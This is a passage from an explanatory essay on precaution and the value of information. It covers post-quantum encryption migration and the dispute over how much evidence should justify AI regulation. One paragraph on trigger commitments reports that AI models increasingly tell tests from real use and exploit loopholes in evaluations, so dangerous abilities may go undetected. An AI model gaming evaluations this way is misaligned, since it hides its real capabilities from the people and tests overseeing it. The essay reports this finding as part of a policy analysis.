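So far the choice has been between acting and never acting, but decision-makers can also wait and learn more. The *value of information* is how much a decision's outcome improves, on average, when someone learns more before making it. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open while they learn. Both depend on *irreversibility*, meaning that people can't undo a choice or its consequences.

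Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous technique works outside the laboratory. If it works, there is a 10% chance of one attack in the next ten years, equally likely in any year. The overall probability of an attack is 2%, so spending $10 million on the checks now prevents $20 million of expected loss, a net benefit of $10 million. But a $1 million study could establish within a year whether the technique works.

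The study has an 80% chance of showing that the checks are unnecessary, which would save $10 million, so the expected saving is $8 million. Waiting a year for the result means going unprotected against a 0.2% chance of attack, an expected loss of $2 million, and the study costs $1 million. Waiting is therefore $5 million better on average than acting now.

Small changes to the example reverse the result. The table gives the net benefit of each course of action, in millions of dollars, compared with doing nothing.

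| Situation | Act now, no study | Study first | Act now and study at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | **15** | 9 |
| Half of the ten-year risk falls in the first year | **10** | 7 | 9 |
| The study would miss a working technique half the time | **10** | 7 | 9 |
| The checks cost $1 million a year and can stop at any time | 10 | 15.2 | **16.2** |

A study could realistically miss half of all working techniques. Active Site's laboratory trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of beginners' success rate. In the example, a reassuring result from such a study would still leave an 11% chance that the technique works. The checks would still be just about worthwhile, so a year's delay would have achieved very little.

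The last row matters most in practice. If a government can stop paying for a measure, it can protect people for a year while it runs the study, then cancel the measure if the study finds nothing. A law that expires unless legislators renew it works this way, which partly answers the complaint that bad rules tend to stay.

Economists have studied this trade-off mostly for pollution. In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Pommeret and Prieur explain that a policy's sunk costs are a reason to wait, while irreparable damage is a reason to act sooner. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, sunk costs and political inflexibility often have the larger effect. This supports waiting, but it comes from problems that usually build up over decades. An epidemic could do most of its damage within months, before any study finished.

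In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of better science can justify earlier prevention, but only under particular assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes in many versions, and arguments about it often go wrong because one side defends a weak version while the other attacks a strong one.

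Governments adopted the best-known weak version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rules out the crudest form of the no-evidence objection but doesn't settle what to do, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires comparing C with e × L.

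A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a much stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Under the Wingspread Statement, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. It sets no minimum size for the harm and no limit on the cost of the precautions.

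Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, calls strong versions of the precautionary principle conceptually unsound and argues that they would leave society worse off. He thinks regulators should instead consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. Both fit the framework above, since aversion to large harms raises L and the study example shows how to calculate the value of information.

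Even the weak version of the precautionary principle conflicts with an important intuition about how to deal with risk, that people should look before they leap, as Gollier et al. (2001) note in *Precautionary principle*. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, also point out that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic industries. The United States accused the European Union of this for years over its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle.

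### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Precautions have risks of their own and nobody can prove they are safe, so a rule that prohibits activities because they might cause harm would prohibit the precautions too. In his view, people believe the principle gives them guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

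After the Fukushima accident, for example, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors as a precaution and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself did. The strong version of the precautionary principle would have required closing the reactors if applied to nuclear power, but keeping them open if applied to expensive electricity.

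The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is necessary and what the response should be. One version might restrict any activity for which scientists know a plausible mechanism leading to catastrophe. Steel then requires the response to be *proportional*, which involves two tests:

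- **Consistency.** The principle must not also forbid the precaution. If a restriction could itself plausibly cause a catastrophe, the same rule that supports it also rules it out.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that are consistent, people should choose the less costly ones.

Under the version just described, a gradual carbon tax passes the consistency test because nobody has a plausible account of how it would cause a catastrophe. Banning all fossil fuels next week would fail because people would starve. Checks on DNA orders would also pass, but a ban on all research with dangerous viruses probably would not, because it could leave the world without vaccines in the next natural epidemic.

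Steel's reply defeats the charge that precaution must be self-contradictory. Sunstein's argument depends on a version in which any harm counts, however small or speculative, and nobody has to adopt that version. But people can still disagree about which conditions should trigger precaution. An official who demands a "plausible mechanism" will restrict far more than one who demands a successful laboratory test. Both can be consistent, so deciding between them requires other grounds. And when two catastrophes are both plausible, someone still has to compare their probabilities.

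### Risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle*, a 2014 paper, Taleb and four co-authors argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for risks of total ruin. They would still use it for most decisions, including those about nuclear power, where they expect even a bad reactor accident to do limited, local damage. They reserve precaution for irreversible harms that could spread worldwide. Anyone who wants to take such a risk would have to show that it is safe.

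They argue that averages mislead when one bad outcome makes recovery impossible. Suppose a bet has a 99% chance of doubling all your money and a 1% chance of losing everything. On average, each bet nearly doubles your wealth, but after a hundred in a row, you have only a 37% chance of having anything left. Similarly, a civilisation that accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of destruction every year has a 63% chance of destroying itself within 1,000 years.

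This is a sound reason not to approve small risks of extinction one at a time, as if each were the only one, but it doesn't follow that the risk must be zero. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every decade, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%.

One objection is that the conclusion depends on what somebody decides to count as ruin. Taleb and his co-authors include genetically modified crops because modified genes could spread through connected ecosystems. Many biologists reply that conventional breeding also releases new combinations of genes, and a large 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb's side can correctly answer that a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, but that applies to conventional breeding as well. A ban can also make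 ruin more likely, because a world that gave up advanced biotechnology would have fewer ways to stop a natural epidemic.

Another objection is that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could dominate every decision. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, L is $80 quadrillion. A $10 million measure that halves the risk of extinction is then worth taking if that risk exceeds 1 in 4 billion. No analyst can tell a 1 in 4 billion risk from one a thousand times smaller, so almost any frightening story would justify such a measure, which is the "Pascal's mugging" problem again.

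Asking for a plausible mechanism, as Ord and colleagues did, rules out many of the stories. Examining e as carefully as L also helps. When nobody understands a danger, nobody knows whether a proposed measure would reduce it, and a measure that might equally well increase the risk has an expected benefit of zero, however large L is. Governments also have limited budgets, so they should compare measures and fund those that remove the most risk for the money. These limits don't give an exact answer for every case, but they let people take ruin seriously without funding everyone who predicts it.

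### Replacing encryption before it breaks

Governments and companies are now making this kind of decision about encryption. Websites, banks and armies rely on methods such as RSA, which is secure only because nobody knows a fast way for today's computers to find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could find them. No such machine exists, and no large-scale break of these methods is publicly known. Replacement methods, called *post-quantum cryptography*, use different mathematics, and switching to them is expensive.

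Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, but they are moving their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

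American and British agencies responded in the same spirit but with different degrees of urgency.

| Organisation | View of the danger | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade quickly; the most sensitive networks should "immediately accelerate" |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Confident in its post-quantum standards | "Aggressively accelerate" the switch, with high-risk systems first |
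| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery is new and valid, but there is no immediate threat | Keep to the existing timetable, which is not optional |

It is consistent to deny that a threat is immediate and still demand faster action, because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them years later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Nobody can take back a copied file, so a study that finishes in 2030 can't protect data copied in 2027.

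Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, it is already too late to protect everything if the years the data must stay secret plus the years the switch will take add up to more than the years until somebody can break the old encryption. For example, if secrets must last ten years, the switch takes ten, and the break comes in fifteen, anything sent between years five and ten will become readable while it still matters. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system.

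Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are different because a forger who learns to fake them in 2035 generally can't go back and deceive someone in 2027. In line with this reasoning, a US executive order from June 2026 requires the most important systems to switch their keys by 2030 and their signatures by 2031.

The lack of a known break is also especially weak evidence here, because a government that could read its rivals' messages would work hard to hide that ability. Britain kept its wartime success against the German Enigma machine largely secret until 1974.

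Most organisations will have to switch anyway, so the relevant C is only the extra cost of switching sooner. Suppose a hospital group could finish in 2028 instead of 2032 for an extra $5 million. If exposure of copied patient records would cost $500 million and finishing early would prevent half of that loss, the threshold is 2%. For delivery schedules that will not matter next month, the loss might be $10 million, and the threshold would be 100%. NIST's advice to start with high-risk systems follows from the same arithmetic. That arithmetic also explains some of the difference between the American and British advice, because the NSA's most urgent instruction was for classified and military networks, where L is largest. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency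 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

A rushed switch costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a repeat of the year-2000 repairs, this time without the years of planning and testing. But the NSA warns that organisations buying equipment without the new protections may have to replace the hardware later. Both the wasted spending and the irreversible damage therefore favour acting now on new purchases, while there is a stronger case for taking time to test with old equipment that works.

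The replacement methods could also prove weak. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's selection process. Days before the December warnings, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Outside cryptographers judged that the work threatened no cryptography in use, and NIST remained confident in its standards.

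Sunstein's objection applies here, since a precaution against broken encryption could itself leave people with broken encryption. A good answer is to encrypt with an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. Engineers can also build systems that make it easy to change methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness.

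Outsiders still have to take the central claim largely on trust. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner, and the eight technology companies that endorsed faster migration were supporting the US government's guidance, so their statements are not independent confirmations. The joint statement also lacks hashes like those Anthropic published for its software flaws, which would let outsiders check the claim later. The companies are bringing forward their own costly migration, which is better evidence that they believe the claim.

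An organisation with long-lived secrets doesn't need to resolve this doubt before acting. It had good reason to switch before December, because of quantum computers and existing deadlines. The new claim only has to be plausible enough to justify the extra cost of switching faster. For the hospital group, that means raising the chance of exposure above 2%. If an organisation's data will be worthless in a month, even a proven weakness would be a reason to fix its live systems, but not to worry about data somebody has already copied.

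## The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Legislators who want to regulate AI have to decide how much evidence of a danger they need before they act. Bengio (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, called this the *evidence dilemma*. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

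The dilemma is most serious for laws that are expensive and hard to repeal, so people who disagree about whether there is "enough evidence" are often thinking of different policies.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsor, Wiener (2024), explained the main duties in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill required developers to test whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid. If it could, they had to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger.

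Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, opposed the bill. In a letter released by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm. The letter cites a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others on openly available models. That paper found that there was too little research to measure the added risk from such models, not that the risk was small.

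Lofgren's other main objection, a stronger one, was that nobody had standard tests that could show with confidence whether a model could cause such harm, so companies would face liability under guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that a federal agency had just published a detailed draft, and that legislators who wait for complete standards will never pass anything. In another letter, the House Science Committee Democrats argued for federal control of the physical tools that a weapon-maker needs. Their argument is about which measure works best, and it could be right even if the danger is real.

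The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected that the bill applied the precautionary principle by requiring developers to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. The objection fits an early text of the bill better than the duties Wiener described in August. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of that early text, describes a "positive safety determination" for developers who could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability.

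Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI abilities are developing. He also objected to selecting models by size, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. On its own, that objection is a reason for a broader law. Casper and colleagues unfairly count Newsom among those who opposed the bill because it addressed harms nobody had observed.

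### Probabilities without past data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the most developed case for a high bar for evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept two ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. One is to use comparable past cases, as insurers do with accidents by similar drivers. The other is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with the frequency of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. They argue that neither is available for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters' estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

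A forecaster's track record doesn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They estimate that showing which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. Those figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. No tournament comes near even that number, so the conclusion still holds.

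They also argue on political grounds that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction estimates is convincing, but it applies less well to smaller disasters. Past biological attacks provide a rough starting rate, and laboratory trials measure part of what AI adds. An unreliable estimate is also no reason to treat the risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under their essay, uncertainty applies in both directions, and that prediction has no track record either. Where they place the burden of proof reflects a view about liberty that people who give more weight to possible victims may not share.

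### Resilience as an alternative

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, for example with early warning systems and better software defences. Many such measures would be useful even if the fears about AI proved wrong. Checks on DNA orders, for instance, also guard against attackers who don't use AI.

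They restated the case in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They don't rule out precaution but want a stronger justification when a measure restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also doubt that restricting the best models would achieve much, because openly available ones are at most a few months behind.

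A few months can still be valuable. Defenders used the period of restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix software flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Resilience doesn't avoid the evidence dilemma either. Somebody has to pay for it before the harm occurs, and a government that can't prepare for everything needs at least a rough idea of which attacks are likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience.

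### Marginal risk as a test for policy

After the veto, a group of academics advised Newsom's office. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This is sensible, because restricting a model that adds no danger would burden people without protecting anyone.

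SB 1047 had contained a version of the same test. Its early text counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The dispute was largely about who should investigate the marginal risk and when. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to understand it before they wrote new rules, whereas the bill would have made developers investigate it.

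The result also depends on the baseline. If each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise the chance of success about sixfold. A regulator should therefore compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. It should also compare the model with the latest competing models to decide whether blocking it would make a difference.

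### Is the evidence skewed?

Casper and colleagues argue that setting a high bar for evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they can train a language model not to make openly hateful statements but miss subtler prejudice in the words it associates with different groups. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

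Uneven evidence can make the danger look larger as well as smaller. Test scores are easier to collect than laboratory results, and in biology the scores suggested a larger gain for beginners than the laboratory trial found. Companies have also published alarming findings about their own products. In April 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues note, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Sceptics may suspect that such reports are advertising, while supporters of regulation may suspect that worse results remain secret. Outside access to the models would help settle both suspicions.

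### Motives and the tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. They ask readers to match three cautious quotations, which are hard to tell apart, to their sources: a 1965 hearing on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against SB 1047.

That resemblance doesn't make the 2024 letter wrong. The same words, "we need more evidence", make a bad argument when the evidence is already strong and a good one when it is weak. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had business interests that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know this, particularly when they have to trust an expert's judgement or data they can't see. But they can assess for themselves the article's argument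 that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence.

Tobacco is also a poor analogy for a harm that nobody has observed. Bommasani and colleagues recount that by 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Cigarette companies were disputing the cause of deaths that had already occurred, and hiding their own research that confirmed it. The case is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but it has little bearing on whether to restrict a product before anybody has been hurt.

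Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted serious damage before they could measure much of it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. However, those researchers were modelling a physical system, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept predictions about systems of that kind, whereas nobody has an equally good model of who will try to build a weapon.

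Each side cites an example from the history of computing that supports its view. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues blame early designers and policymakers who left security until it was hard to add. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the US restricted encryption software because officials feared it would help criminals. The government later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These examples show that governments can act too late or too early, but two selected cases aren't enough to tell which mistake is more common.

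### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues make their best argument by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. *Process* rules govern how developers do their work, like the requirement to print nutrition facts. Ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would reduce it.

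They list fifteen such objectives, most of which require developers to document something, such as their risk assessments or shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each met only the objective of creating a government AI institute. Four of the objectives have support from both sides of the dispute.

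| Rule | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of tests and safety plans | What a company knows about its models | Anything the company never tested |
| Incident reports | Real misuse, accidents and near misses | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Testing by outsiders | Whether the company's results hold up | Abilities that appear only outside tests |
| Whistleblower protection | Findings that a company has kept secret | Dangers that no employee knows about |

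Lofgren opposed SB 1047 but supported its whistleblower provisions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend all four measures in the table. The personal divisions are also smaller than the public argument suggests, since Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and Narayanan advised on it.

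Sceptics have a particular reason to want incident reports, because they would make a quiet period more informative. In the earlier Bayesian example, if better reporting raised the chance of a visible incident from 20% to 50%, the analyst's estimate after a quiet period would be 18% instead of 26%.

Casper and colleagues say that registering a model that turns out to be harmless imposes a practically negligible burden. That is fair for registration but less so for the whole list of measures, because outside testing takes skilled staff, access for outsiders creates security risks, and published details can help attackers. These drawbacks are still usually far smaller than those of a ban, so the measures require correspondingly less evidence.

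California has since taken this route. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not prohibit companies from releasing models above a set level of danger. In a press release about the bill, the California State Senate quotes the finding by Bommasani and colleagues that evidence of weapons risks had grown even between March and June 2025.

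### Commitments triggered by a test

Process rules produce evidence but don't determine what anyone does with it. In a *trigger commitment*, a developer agrees in advance to take a stated step if a test gives a stated result. People can agree on what should happen if a model becomes dangerous even if they disagree about when it will.

According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage such risks. Google's framework, for example, includes a critical level at which a model could cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold below that level in 2025. The alert gave the company time to prepare for the critical level, which it thought a revised model might reach within months.

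The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also describes a stricter design, in which developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The two designs differ most when the evidence is poor. A company that runs weak tests, or none, can carry on if only evidence of danger triggers a safeguard, but it has to wait if release requires evidence of safety. The stricter design guards better against missed warnings, but it may hold back many harmless models because safety is hard to demonstrate.

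Both designs depend on the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Companies also write most of these commitments themselves and can revise them, as Anthropic did when it updated its definition of the CB-2 threshold. A law or an outside body could require a company to explain such a change before it takes effect.

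### The argument in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that combines both kinds of rule. The rules that would produce evidence are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. The substantive rules, which need a stronger case, are government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

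David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In September, Sacks had told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

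The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable, and some supporters of regulation share it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. As with tobacco, though, a company's motive doesn't settle whether its position is right. It is more useful to ask whether a particular clause would burden small rivals more than it protects the public.

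Sacks has made that kind of objection too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his criticism of a draft bill that covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks thinks some of its ideas could be reasonable for the leading companies, but he expects the threshold to eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Newsom had the opposite worry, that a size threshold would miss small but dangerous models. Regulators could meet Sacks's objection by raising the threshold regularly, but to meet Newsom's they would need to test what a model can do.

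Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them a reason to prevent it without anyone having to prove the danger in advance. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $500 billion risked causing $5 trillion of damage, it could lose only a tenth of that amount, so its incentive to be careful would be too weak for the largest disasters. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular model had contributed to the harm.

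Some outside evaluators already work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. These arrangements reduce selective disclosure, but the companies still set the terms.

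### What would change people's minds

Several participants have named evidence that they would want before supporting stricter rules.

| Who | What they asked for | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren | Standard tests of whether a model could cause mass harm | Developers run more tests, but models have become better at recognising them |
| Newsom | Analysis of how AI abilities are developing | His advisers found growing evidence of risk, and he signed a transparency law |
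| Casado | Knowledge of the marginal risk | The largest laboratory trial found no significant gain for beginners, but would probably have missed a doubling of their low success rate |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Comparable past cases or a sound theory behind any probability used to justify restrictions | Neither exists for human extinction |

Only Newsom has clearly changed position, and the law he later supported was of a different kind from the one he had vetoed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should be ready to change course if the trajectory of AI changes, but they don't specify how large a change would justify doing so. Casper and colleagues don't name a finding that would make them abandon their fifteen objectives. This omission is easier to defend for rules meant to gather information than it would be for a ban.

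Active Site plans to repeat its laboratory trial. Before the results arrive, sceptics could state what success rate among beginners using AI would lead them to accept restrictions on a model, and supporters of restrictions could state what rate would lead them to relax some. An unwelcome result would be harder to dismiss if the repeat were also large enough to detect a moderate effect.
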